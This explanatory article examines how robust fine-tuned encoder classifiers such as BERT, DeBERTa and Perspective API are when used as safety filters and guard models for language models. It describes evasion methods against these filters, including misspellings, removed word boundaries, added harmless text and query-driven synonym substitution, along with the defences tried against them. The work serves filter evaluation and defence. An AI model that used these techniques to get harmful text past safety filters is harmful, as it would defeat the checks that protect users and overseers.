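# How robust fine-tuned encoder classifiers are as safety filters and guard models

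## Encoder safety filters and what it means for one to be robust

A safety filter is a classifier that decides whether a text may enter or leave a larger system. Here that system contains a large language model, the guarded model, which answers questions or carries out tasks. The filter is meant to block requests for harmful help, harmful answers, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has planted in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Language models are also trained to refuse such things, but that training is imperfect. A jailbreak is a prompt that leads a model to do what it learned to refuse.

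Many safety filters are small encoders. An encoder reads a whole text at once, in both directions, and turns it into a vector (a list of numbers) instead of generating text. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Developers take an encoder already trained on ordinary text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples labeled "harmful" or "harmless". The resulting filter needs little enough compute to check every message, and it often does well on test sets that resemble its training data. It is harder to establish how well the filter works when someone rewrites a text to get past it, partly because researchers use the word "robust" for several different properties.

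### How an encoder filter reaches a decision

The filter first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the Google paper that set the pattern for most later encoders, used a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The model looks up a stored vector for each token and adds a vector for the token's position. A word with one changed letter is often missing from the vocabulary, so the filter splits it into several tokens whose vectors are quite different from the original word's, although a human reader hardly notices the change.

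The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in the smaller BERT. In every layer each token's vector takes in information from all the other tokens, to its left and to its right. A special classification token stands in front of the text, and its vector after the last layer, h, serves as the summary of the whole. In the smaller BERT, h has 768 entries. A linear layer multiplies h by a matrix W that has one row per label. For a filter with two labels, W holds only 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers, and the product is a pair of raw scores, w₀·h for harmless and w₁·h for harmful. The softmax function turns the pair into probabilities that add up to one:

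p(harmful | x) = exp(w₁·h) / (exp(w₀·h) + exp(w₁·h))

The filter blocks the text x if this probability is above a threshold τ and otherwise lets it through. This takes a single pass through the network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement eight years after BERT.

In the last two steps, the rule "block if p is above τ" is equivalent to "block if (w₁ − w₀)·h is above log(τ / (1 − τ))". The filter therefore divides the 768-dimensional space of vectors with a flat plane and blocks every text whose vector falls on one side. Changing τ shifts the plane without changing its orientation. The earlier layers, which map the text to h, are more complicated. Rewording a harmful text gets it past the filter if the change moves h to the other side of the plane.

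Fine-tuning sets the parameters. For a training text x with correct label y, the standard loss is the cross-entropy,

L = −log p(y | x)

which is 0.01 when the model gives the right label a probability of 0.99, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. Confident mistakes cost the most. Training then changes the parameters in small steps that lower the average loss over the labelled examples. Only W is new at this stage. The model's other 110 million parameters come from pretraining, in which BERT learned to guess hidden tokens, 15% of each text, from the words on either side. Fine-tuning adjusts every one of them and not just W, and it needs to, since the summary vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until then, as Devlin and colleagues point out. It is also quick: an hour on a single Google TPU was enough to reproduce any result in their paper.

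The training loss is computed only on the texts in the training set. No term in it rewards giving a reworded text the same score as the original, so any stability under rewording must come from pretraining or from the variety of the training examples, unless developers add a method to encourage it.

### The encoders in use, and the decoder alternative

Three successors of BERT are common in safety filters. One is DistilBERT, a compressed BERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, kept every second layer and trained this smaller "student" to reproduce all the probabilities the larger "teacher" assigns. These include the small probabilities on wrong answers, which hold information about how the teacher generalises. The student kept 97% of BERT's score on a collection of language-understanding tasks.

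DeBERTa handles word order differently, using separate vectors for a token's content and its position. During pretraining, its third version (He, Gao and Chen, 2021, *DeBERTaV3*) learns to tell whether each token is the original or a plausible replacement from a small generator, instead of guessing hidden words. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, introduced a redesign called ModernBERT, which they trained on two trillion tokens. It accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for the older encoders. They list detecting toxic prompts among its uses.

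| Encoder | Layers | Entries in h | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 110 million |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 768 | 66 million |
| DeBERTaV3-xsmall | 12 | 384 | 71 million (22 million without token vectors) |
| DeBERTaV3-small | 6 | 768 | 142 million (44 million without token vectors) |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 12 | 768 | 184 million (86 million without token vectors) |
| ModernBERT-base | 22 | 768 | 149 million |
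| ModernBERT-large | 28 | 1,024 | 395 million |

DeBERTa has two reported parameter counts because some developers include the token vectors and others do not. Its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and at 768 numbers each, their vectors come to about 98 million parameters, more than all the layers combined.

A guard model is a model trained to act as a language model's safety filter, and it need not be an encoder. Decoder guard models start from a text-generating language model. They read from left to right, so each token's vector depends only on what came before it, and they write their verdict as text. They are also much larger than encoders. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compares its own encoders of 145 to 209 million parameters with decoder guards such as WildGuard (7 billion), Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard (20 billion), which need far more compute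 to run. A decoder guard can also give a numerical score, which is the probability that the next word of its verdict is "unsafe" rather than "safe". Some decoder guards write out a chain of reasoning before their verdict.

### Where filters sit

An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the guarded model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Output filters usually check the prompt too, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on the question. Agents that browse or use tools also need a filter on the material they fetch, since prompt injections arrive through it.

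One encoder can serve in several of these places. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, attached three linear layers to a single ModernBERT-large vector. They classify whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response complies or refuses, so that refusing a harmful request does not count as a violation. The training loss is the sum of the three cross-entropies.

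How much text the filter sees at once also matters. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, compared filters that judge a single input or output with filters that read the whole conversation. The single-text filters varied widely in how often they blocked harmless prompts, while most conversation-level filters seldom blocked them, probably because the history helps distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that looks like it. An encoder with a 512-token window cannot read a long conversation in one piece. Na found that 512 tokens suffice on public benchmarks, but that result reflects the benchmarks, where most texts are short or have their decisive content near the start.

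A filter can also leave some decisions to another model. Minko and colleagues use their encoder as a first stage that decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a larger guard. The guard can correct the encoder's errors only when the encoder is uncertain. If the encoder gives a harmful text a score near zero, the text never reaches the second stage.

### Error rates and the threshold

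Filters make two kinds of error. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts the filter lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it blocks. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful texts the filter catches, which equals one minus the false negative rate.

All of these numbers depend on the filter's threshold. A higher threshold blocks fewer texts, both harmful and harmless, which lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. *PromptShield* (2025) shows this trade-off for Prompt Guard, a small prompt-injection detector from Meta. At the default threshold of 0.5, the detector caught 22.8% of injections and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. At 0.999, it caught 17.0% and flagged 1.8%. Lowering the false positive rate to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, which reduced recall to 12.8%. The scores are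 clearly not useful as probabilities, since 1.8% of the harmless texts scored above 0.999.

For this reason, many studies report recall at a fixed false positive rate, commonly 1%. They find the threshold at which the filter reaches that rate on harmless texts and measure recall there. The result depends only on how the filter ranks texts, not on the scale of its scores, so very different models can be compared. It can also differ greatly from the headline accuracy. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter decoder to reason before its verdict and averaged the results over nine safety tests. At the default threshold, it caught 76.9% of harmful texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With false positives held to 1%, recall dropped to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% without the reasoning step. The reasoning had pushed nearly all scores towards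 0 or 1, including those for wrong verdicts, so no threshold could separate the errors from the correct decisions. At the same 1% rate, Na measured 44.8% recall for the ModernBERT guard.

The reason for caring about a number as small as 1% is that harmful prompts are rare in ordinary use. Take 100,000 prompts of which 100 are harmful, and a filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful prompts and lets 5 through. It also blocks 1% of 99,900 harmless prompts, which is 999. Of the 1,094 prompts it blocks, fewer than 9 in 100 are harmful. This last share is the filter's precision. For a proportion π of harmful texts, recall r and false positive rate f,

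precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

and when π is tiny, the ratio r/f decides nearly everything. In the example the ratio is 95. The example is a generous one, too. At the 44.8% recall of Na's guard the filter would block 45 harmful prompts, and still the same 999 harmless ones.

Real detectors behave as the formula predicts. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports the precision of two fine-tuned prompt-injection detectors as the share of injections in the traffic varies. When 10% of texts are injections, precision is 89.3% for a DeBERTa-v3 detector and 81.3% for a DistilBERT detector. When 0.1% are injections, as in the worked example, precision is 7.0% and 3.8%. The detectors and their thresholds stay the same throughout, and the figures imply r/f ratios of about 75 and 39.

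Summary scores can hide the problem. A popular one is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 that raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases are attacks. The false positive rate also depends on which harmless texts are in the test. Several detectors in the paper flagged harmless cases more often when they resembled attacks, so a rate measured on easy texts is a poor estimate of the rate on traffic full of, say, security questions.

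### Four meanings of "robust"

In the weakest sense, a robust filter is one that tolerates accidental noise, such as typing errors, dropped characters and stray formatting. Nobody chooses these changes to cause a failure, so the natural test is to apply many random ones and average the results. Such a test can miss a rare failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

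A filter may also be robust to unfamiliar data, meaning harmless texts and known kinds of attack that differ from its training set. Fine-tuned encoders have a poor record here. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two DeBERTa-v3 detectors, from the companies ProtectAI and Deepset, on a large outside collection. The ProtectAI detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts, but it caught just 8% of indirect injections (those that arrive in fetched material) and none of the harmful requests. The Deepset detector caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. It is a little unfair to fault an injection detector for missing plainly harmful requests, since detecting those is a different task, but catching indirect injections is part of its job.

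In practice, an operator sets the threshold once and the attacks change afterwards. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) simulated this by keeping the threshold fixed. The 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 22% of indirect injections meant to elicit harmful content and 69% of those meant to take over the model's behaviour. Most of the missed texts scored far below the threshold, so lowering it modestly would catch few of them.

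Testing a filter on unfamiliar data requires care in splitting the examples. To train output filters, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, collected answers from 16 language models to the same set of questions. They kept all answers to a given question on the same side of the split, because a random split would have put the same questions in both training and test data, and a filter could have scored well by remembering them. They also tested the filters on two outside benchmarks.

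A filter can also be robust to wrong training labels, meaning that they do it little harm. Na flipped a growing share of labels at random and retrained. The ModernBERT guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only slightly, from 83.0 with clean labels to 82.2 with 10% flipped and 80.6 with 30%. Real labelling errors, however, are seldom random. Jeon and colleagues took their labels from a majority vote of seven automated judges, whose agreement was about 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges differed systematically, according to how they defined harm, and voting does not remove an error that most of them share. The labels in their outside test also describe the prompt rather than the answer, so an output filter may be counted as missing harmful content when it rightly passes a refusal.

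The remaining sense is robustness to an attacker who deliberately changes a text until it gets past the filter. The results above don't establish this, because a guard that tolerates 30% random label errors may still fail on a carefully reworded prompt. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes poisoning, in which the attacker controls some of the training data or labels, from evasion, in which the attacker changes only the text given to a finished model. Attacks on safety filters are mostly evasion.

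### Attackers, tests and proofs

A claim of robustness to attack is meaningful only with a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, see and try. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a safety filter, the attacker's usual goal is a false negative, meaning that a harmful text gets through. Capabilities are hard to define for text. Research on images can limit the attacker to changes too small to see, but language has no such obvious measure, and studies variously limit the number of characters, words or added tokens. The altered text must also keep its effect, because a prompt that passes the filter but means nothing to the guarded model is useless to the attacker. When studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal, some count every text that passes the filter, while others count only those that also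 draw a harmful answer.

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. White-box attacks assume full knowledge, grey-box attacks assume partial knowledge, such as the design but not the parameters, and black-box attacks assume little or none beyond the ability to send inputs and see the outcome. A white-box attacker can calculate how the score responds to each token, while a black-box attacker has to learn this by trial and error. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and justifies white-box tests mainly as a way to probe the worst case. For encoder filters the worst case is plausible, because developers publish the weights of many of them for anyone to download and study. Keeping a model secret is also a weak defence, since an input that fools one model often fools another with different training data and a different design.

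An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues say a test without one has "very limited utility". Existing attacks were designed for existing defences, so their failure against a new defence may show only that nobody has adapted them yet. Attackers broke most of the defences proposed against such attacks by 2019 soon after publication, typically after reading how they worked.

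Let A(x) be the set of all versions of a text x that the threat model permits. Robust accuracy is the share of test texts for which the filter decides correctly on every member of A(x). If an attacker may replace exactly three words in a 50-word prompt, with ten candidates for each, A(x) already contains 19.6 million versions, and an attack tries only some of them. Each success proves that the filter is not robust on that text, but after a failed attack, the filter might still misclassify an untried version. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A fixed list of altered examples, written before anyone saw the filter, also gives an upper bound, usually a looser one.

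A certificate works from the other side. It is a mathematical proof that the decision on a given text stays the same for every member of A(x), tried or untried. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts with both a correct decision and such a proof, and it is a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose a filter catches 960 of 1,000 harmful prompts, an attack then gets 300 of these through, and proofs of robustness cover 410. The share of the 1,000 prompts on which the filter is truly robust lies between 41% and 66%, and these results can't narrow the range further. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, explains that an exact check is computationally intractable for networks of ordinary size, while faster methods rely on approximations that fail to certify many texts on which the network is robust. Some certificates also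 hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

The lower bound also covers only the attacks in its threat model. A proof against the replacement of three words doesn't cover a complete paraphrase. As Carlini and colleagues stress, the bound applies only to the texts in the test set. It doesn't guarantee anything about a new prompt unless the filter computes a new certificate for that prompt when it arrives.

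## Perspective API and altered spelling

Perspective API is a free online service that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in February 2017 and will shut it down on December 31, 2026. In the month it launched, researchers lowered its scores by making small spelling changes. Almost five years later, Jigsaw moved part of the service to an encoder that reads text byte by byte, partly to withstand such changes.

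### The service and its models

A client program sends a text to Perspective API and receives a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way likely to drive people out of a discussion. According to *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017), the training labels came from panels of ten people who rated comments from "very toxic" to "very healthy". *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) lists *The New York Times* and Spain's *El País* among the adopters. Jigsaw once reported 500 million requests a day, and its *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* gives almost two billion.

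Jigsaw designed Perspective API for conversations between people, and developers later applied it to language models. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's engineering lead said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to measure toxic output and to remove toxic text from training data. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 61 use it to help evaluate language models and 29 use it to filter training data.

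In 2020, Perspective's toxicity score came from a convolutional neural network rather than a fine-tuned encoder, according to *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a benchmark that tests how readily language models produce toxic text. *Lost in Distillation* (Chvasta, Lees and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of this type that Jigsaw built. It has 300 pattern detectors for runs of two tokens, 300 for runs of three, and so on up to six. Each detector slides along the text and passes on only its strongest response, so the final classifier receives 1,500 numbers. The network is fast, but no detector can relate words that don't fit within a six-token span.

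Perspective API first used BERT to train other models, which computed the scores. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) summarises Jigsaw's documentation as describing a multilingual BERT distilled into a convolutional network for each language. On December 9, 2021, Jigsaw launched ten new languages on a fine-tuned encoder. Existing languages, including English, kept their older models at that point, and Jigsaw planned to move them to the new encoder over time.

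A Perspective score can overstate the probability that a comment is toxic on sites where toxic comments are rare. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the score on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability of toxicity in that collection, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of a site's comments are toxic, the odds fall to 9 × 0.01/0.99, and the probability is about 8%.

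### Altered comments in 2017

Hosseini and colleagues had only black-box access, through a public demonstration page that returned a score for any phrase. They took nine toxic sample phrases from the site and made small changes by hand to the offensive words, such as misspellings and added punctuation. The changes lowered the range of scores from 79–91% to 2–20%, and the average from 85% to 14%. A change that worked on a word in one phrase was likely to work on the same word in another, so an attacker could reuse it.

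Random misspellings were less effective, so the service was somewhat robust to accidental noise, but it still failed against someone who tried several changes and kept the best. Results from nine hand-picked phrases cannot establish an attack success rate for comments in general, but they show that failures were easy to find.

The same team also negated the nine phrases so that each one denied the insult, but the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. The service evidently reacted to the offensive words themselves and hardly to the meaning of the sentence, which helps explain why disguising those words was enough to lower the scores.

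### Why one letter matters

Many classifiers of that period looked up whole words in a fixed vocabulary and replaced every word outside it with the same "unknown" token, so a misspelled insult became indistinguishable from a misspelled compliment. BERT and its successors split such words into smaller tokens, which preserve some information about the original word. The encoder can learn to recognise the word from these pieces and their context, but only if its training data includes enough similar misspellings, and a fine-tuning set contains few of the possible ones.

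Human readers handle altered spelling much better than small filters do. Reading research suggests that the middle letters of a word matter less to them than the first and last. A large language model also processes text as tokens, but its training data includes so much misspelled text that it can usually infer the intended word. A small filter may therefore fail to recognize an altered request that the guarded model can easily interpret.

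Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested how much it matters whether a classifier processes words or characters. They rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier papers, none of them a fine-tuned transformer. Five processed words and two processed short runs of characters. The attacker could change the text freely but could not see the models' parameters. The team tried six automatic changes of three kinds: altering words, altering word boundaries, and adding harmless words.

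Removing word boundaries cut F1 on the hateful class to between 0.00 and 0.01 for all five word-based models, from starting values of 0.43 to 0.76. The two character-based models fell from 0.75 to 0.54 and 0.56 under the same attack. Most of the character sequences they use were still intact, whereas a word-based model processed the whole comment as one unknown word. Attackers still target tokenisation in newer systems, and Meta changed it in Prompt Guard 2 for this reason.

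The unknown token can also make a model look better than it is. One of the word-based classifiers seemed good at passing tweets that were rude but not hateful. On average, over 40% of the words in these tweets were missing from its vocabulary, and the model had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text.

### Normalising and correcting the text

The simplest defence is to clean the text before it reaches the classifier. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains many variants of ordinary letters, such as full-width and decorative forms. Unicode's compatibility normalisation converts these to the ordinary letters. It takes almost no computing time and requires no retraining. It does not correct plain misspellings. It also does not convert the Cyrillic "а" to the similar-looking Latin "a", because they are different letters. Some meaning is lost when it converts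 superscripts to ordinary digits, so 2⁵ becomes 25.

A developer can go further and merge lookalike letters, remove accents or delete invisible characters. These steps do little harm to English text but can badly damage text in other languages. Accents distinguish words in Vietnamese. Several Hindi vowel signs belong to the same Unicode category as accents, so a program that strips accents can strip vowels too. Persian spelling uses an invisible character inside many words. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin lookalikes would corrupt ordinary Russian. A multilingual filter therefore has to identify the script first, and perhaps apply the stronger steps only to words that mix scripts. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest changing digits back into letters as an easy answer to one of their attacks, but this would also garble real prices and dates.

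To counter misspellings, Gröndahl and colleagues ran a spell-checker over the altered texts and, separately, retrained the classifiers on altered examples. The table gives F1 on the hateful class for their misspelling attack.

| Classifier | Original text | Misspelled | With spell-checker | Retrained on misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
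| Characters, neural network | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Words, convolutional-recurrent, first dataset | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Words, convolutional-recurrent, second dataset | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Words, convolutional-recurrent, third dataset | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Words, recurrent | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Words, logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

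The spell-checker helped every model. It brought the recurrent network almost back to its original score, but the third convolutional-recurrent model regained less than half of what it had lost. A spell-checker also can't reliably distinguish an unfamiliar correct word from a misspelling, so it may "correct" surnames, slang, dialect spellings and words from another language. This can turn a harmless word into an insult or remove an insult. Hosseini and colleagues expected more false alarms for this reason, but neither team measured them separately.

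Spelling correction poses a serious risk to dialects because Perspective already treated them unequally. Hartmann and colleagues cite work showing that it disproportionately flagged African-American English. They could not establish why, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the comments or what instructions the labellers received. That disparity cannot be attributed to spelling correction, but a corrector built on standard English would rewrite the same speakers' words before scoring them, so an operator would need to test the combined effect of the correction and the existing bias.

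### Training on noisy text

Retraining the classifier on altered spellings avoids rewriting anyone's text. Gröndahl and colleagues added an altered copy of every training example, harmless as well as hateful. The harmless copies are important because if only the toxic examples contain misspellings, the classifier can learn that bad spelling is itself a sign of toxicity and wrongly flag harmless text by people writing in a second language.

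Retraining works best when the alterations are predictable. When characters were replaced by a fixed rule, four of the five word-based models returned to roughly their original scores, because the altered words joined the vocabulary. Random changes have too many possible results for retraining to cover. A word of n letters can be split in two in n − 1 places, so a sentence of ten six-letter words has 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million, versions in which every word is split. Retraining did not help word-based models when the attack removed word boundaries, because each comment became a new "word". When the attack added harmless words, retraining lowered one model's F1 from 0.45 to 0.30, probably because the training classes were so unbalanced.

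Compressing a large model can remove robustness it has gained, and an ordinary test set may not show the loss. Chvasta and colleagues trained a BERT on human-labelled comments, used it to score 28 million more, and trained a convolutional network on the results. The smaller network matched BERT or did slightly better on ordinary comments. On HateCheck, a set of short test cases that each probe one ability, its AUROC was 0.664, compared with 0.831 for BERT. Swapped characters were among the categories with the largest gaps.

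### Reading bytes instead of words

Jigsaw's 2021 encoder did away with the fixed vocabulary. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, built it on Charformer, a design that learns how to group characters while it trains. The text enters as bytes, the units in which computers store it. For each position i, the model forms one vector for each of four blocks that contain it, one to four bytes long, and gives each block a score. A softmax turns the four scores into weights, and the model adds up the weighted vectors:

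X̂ᵢ = P₁ᵢX₁ᵢ + P₂ᵢX₂ᵢ + P₃ᵢX₃ᵢ + P₄ᵢX₄ᵢ

Here X₃ᵢ is the vector of the three-byte block and P₃ᵢ is its weight. The model then averages neighbouring positions, which halves the sequence length, and passes the result to an ordinary transformer stack. A changed letter affects the vectors near it but leaves the rest of the word in a familiar form.

In pretraining, the model learned to restore missing stretches of text. Half of the text came from web pages and half from a private collection of 4.6 billion comments and messages. This task required a decoder, which Jigsaw removed before deployment. The deployed model is an encoder with a linear layer on top, fine-tuned on 38 million labelled records. The smaller version has 102 million parameters and the larger one has 268 million.

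Lees and colleagues tested four classifiers on disguised English comments without giving them extra training: the smaller byte-level model, the older Perspective service, a multilingual BERT that Jigsaw had pretrained on comments, and mT5-small, a general multilingual model with a fixed vocabulary. They replaced letters at random with substitutes that people can still read, varying the share replaced from 0 to 50% in steps of ten points. The classifiers performed about equally on the clean comments. All four got worse as the share grew, but the byte-level model did best at every level of disguise.

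The team then fine-tuned two of the models on comments with 30% of the letters replaced. The byte-level model recovered completely, to an AUROC of 0.860, while mT5-small reached 0.845, which was 2.1 points below its own result on clean text. Reading bytes and training on noise evidently work well together. However, these results don't establish robustness to an attacker, because the team replaced letters at random instead of searching for the most effective substitutions, and the fine-tuned models had been trained on the same kind of noise. Lees and colleagues say they did not try to reproduce a realistic range of attacks.

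The design also helped with emoji. On a test of hateful statements that use them, the smaller model was right 90.0% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 87.9% for an English-only DeBERTa. The design helped very little with veiled insults that contain no offensive words, where the difficulty is in the meaning. Even the larger version had an AUROC of 0.607 on these, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic text after the update.

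Adding harmless text also defeats character-based classifiers. In the 2018 experiments, it lowered the scores of the two character-based models from 0.75 to between 0.47 and 0.50, a larger drop than any misspelling caused. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to classifiers weighing the whole text, so enough harmless material can outweigh a hateful part, even though one hateful part is enough to make a comment hateful. Retraining brought the two models' scores back up to between 0.67 and 0.72.

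Using bytes makes sequences longer, which slows the model because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons between positions in a transformer layer. Halving the sequence and dropping the decoder raised fine-tuning speed from 18.3 to 32.9 steps a second. The larger version, which Jigsaw deployed, still had a median response time of about 200 milliseconds. In English, both byte-level versions were slightly less accurate than the comment-trained BERT, with an AUROC of 0.977 against 0.982. Across all twelve test languages, the byte-level models did better, averaging 0.910 and 0.919 against 0.840.

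The 512-byte limit on each training input also leaves less room for text in some other scripts. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a Hindi character takes three, so an input can hold 512 English letters but only about 170 Hindi characters. Some biases also remained. In Korean and Japanese, harmless sentences containing a word for "homosexual" scored at least as high as toxic sentences about half the time or more. This probably reflects the training comments more than using bytes, since mT5-small, fine-tuned on the same data, did worse on more of the combinations of language and identity.

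### Results that nobody can repeat

In 2018 Gröndahl and colleagues retested Perspective on the altered phrases from 2017. The phrases' average score had risen from 0.14 to 0.72. Jigsaw had clearly updated the model, but it is hard to say how much more robust it had become. The average for the unaltered phrases had also risen, from 0.85 to 0.94, so part of the change was a general rise in scores. The altered phrases were also public by then, and Jigsaw could have trained on them. A new attack, which combined changed word boundaries with harmless text, lowered the scores of all nine phrases to 0.37 or less. At the time, Perspective labelled anything below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic.

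Jigsaw numbered its models internally, but users could not request a particular version. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compares version 1 of the toxicity classifier with version 5 and shows that the later one treated words such as "gay" and "lesbian" much more fairly. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained the model without a change log and announced updates only in an online group, which it said could not cover them all.

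When researchers rescored the prompts of *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version of Perspective API, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a standard toxicity benchmark. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that many studies scored new model outputs but kept the old published scores for the prompts. Mixing versions in this way made the models look less toxic than a single version would have.

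Robustness figures are particularly sensitive to updates to Perspective's model because they depend on a difference between two scores. If an attack lowers a score by 0.7 one year and by 0.2 the next, the cause may be a better defence, a shifted scale or training on the published examples. A researcher would have to run old and new attacks on both models to tell which, but the old model is no longer available. The disguised-text results of Lees and colleagues have the same problem, since one of their baselines was the pre-update version of Perspective.

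*Whispering Experts* (2024) replaced Perspective with a public classifier based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, because Perspective did not let users fix a version. The new classifier's results are repeatable, but it agreed only moderately with Perspective, with a chance-corrected score of 0.66, so its results are not interchangeable with older Perspective results.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes Perspective's closure to lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Others can use the archive to check past claims about those texts, but not to test new attacks or defences, because it can't score newly altered comments. Researchers would need the models themselves for that, and Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release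 the versions for each language.

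## BERT classifiers under word substitution and paraphrase

An attacker can also replace words without misspelling any. Spell-checking and reading the text as bytes don't help against this. In 2019, an attack of this kind lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT classifiers from over 85% to under 20%. Two later studies found that many of the altered texts had changed in meaning, and concluded that BERT is more robust than it had appeared. This objection holds for film reviews but only partly for safety filters, because someone who wants a harmful request answered doesn't need the wording to be natural or exact.

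### Replacing words with near-synonyms

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT on five tasks. Three were sentiment tasks that involved classifying reviews as positive or negative, one was sorting news items into four topics, and one was telling fake news from real. The team then ran an automatic attack that replaced words with near-synonyms on 1,000 test texts from each task. The attack had black-box access to the classifier, including its confidence scores.

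| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words replaced | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full text | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

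Two older kinds of network were less accurate than BERT under attack on every task, scoring between 0.0% and 16.4%. When the team replaced the same share of words at random, BERT classified 68.3% of the single sentences and 80.8% of the news items correctly. BERT therefore tolerates random substitutions fairly well, and most of the damage came from targeting the words that mattered most to its decision.

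The attack needed hundreds or thousands of queries per text, and every reply had to include a score. An operator can prevent this by returning only "allowed" or "blocked" and limiting the number of attempts, unless the filter's weights are public. Attacking a different model first helped little in this experiment. On full film reviews, BERT correctly classified 88% to 90% of the texts that had fooled one of the older networks. Attacks may transfer better between two encoders fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, since they are much more alike.

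Accuracy under attack also combines false positives and false negatives. In the fake-news task, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier call a real article fake and much harder to make it call a fake article real. An attacker evading a safety filter only benefits when the filter labels harmful text harmless, so these figures are not false negative rates.

### Whether the altered texts kept their meaning

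Jin and colleagues asked people to check 100 review sentences that the attack had altered to fool one of the older networks. The readers gave the altered sentence the same sentiment as the original 92% of the time. They rated the pairs' similarity at 0.91 on average, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar).

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected to asking people whether two passages are similar, because passages that differ in a few words look similar even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". The same attack, run against BERT, averaged 3.28. For half the texts, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original. Readers who saw real and altered sentences mixed together told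 them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

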